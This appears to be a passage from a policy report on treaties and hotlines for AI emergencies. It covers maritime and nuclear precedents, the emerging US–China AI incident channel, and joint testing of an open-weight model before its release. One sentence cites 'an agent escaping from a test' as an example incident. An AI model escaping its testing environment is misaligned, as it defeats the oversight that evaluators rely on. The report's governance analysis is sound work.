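The treaty that followed is a better guide for AI than the bombing, because states agreed in advance on when intervention is allowed instead of relying on an uncertain legal defence. The convention, agreed in November 1969, lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a shipping accident. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's flag state first, but it can skip this in cases of extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay compensation if they go further than reasonably necessary. A 1973 protocol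 extended the treaty to other harmful substances.

### Agreeing before the emergency

A similar treaty for AI could stay inactive until an emergency triggered it. States would agree in advance on which test results count as an emergency, who must answer a request, and what the host state will do while experts check the evidence. A modest version might require the host state to delay a release for up to 30 days if two national institutes reported the same dangerous result. The state that requested the delay would compensate the developer if the result proved wrong.

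Such an agreement could even specify what happens if a government does not reply. In 2004 Liberia agreed that the United States could stop and search Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges a request but does not answer it within two hours, the United States may treat the lack of an answer as permission to board. Liberia, a small state with many registered ships, accepted this in exchange for American goodwill. The United States and China have much less reason to let foreigners delay their best AI companies, and Chatham House's doubts about treaties apply fully here. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

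Agreements like this tend to follow disasters. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, in September 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. They negotiated it quickly because it required states only to share information. A duty to stop a release would be much harder to agree on, and copies of an open-weight model would still be in circulation after the first disaster.

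Shared testing is easier to arrange. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can produce joint results within a week of an announcement, leaving a few days for a decision. But China took no part in it. If Chinese institutes had used the same tests, the two sides could at least have argued about policy instead of facts. The drawback is that sharing a good test for hacking skills shows the other side what a government can detect and which attacks it fears most.

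#### The American-Chinese channel

The United States and China began to build a channel for AI emergencies in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI again in September, alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

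In November, Bessent gave a little more detail about the plans, saying that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and would alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment would not affect the release of a commercial model.

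EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements about the channel do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and take action. That seems right. A hotline alone would have achieved little in the four days after 23 July, because somebody in Beijing would also have needed the authority to call Moonshot and the expertise to judge the evidence.

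The right people also have to answer when one government calls the other. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly for a different reason. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular exercises with a fictional model would help to create that habit, and would reveal problems such as an out-of-date phone number before a real emergency.

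Another problem is that the channel is for "incidents", which normally suggests something that has already happened, such as an agent escaping from a test. A company that publishes a model on schedule, with its government's knowledge, has not had an incident. Unless the two governments agree that a dangerous test result also counts, officials could follow the procedure correctly and still send the first alert after the weights are public. Brookings lists the treatment of open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

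Britain is not part of this channel, although AISI did half the work of testing Kimi K3. In an emergency, Britain would have to ask Washington to pass on the warning or contact Beijing through ordinary diplomacy. It could prepare by agreeing with CAISI now on what test result would justify an alert, and by finding out who in the Chinese government would read an alert sent at the weekend. In 2026, Kimi K3's test results came out on a Thursday, and Moonshot published the weights the following Monday.
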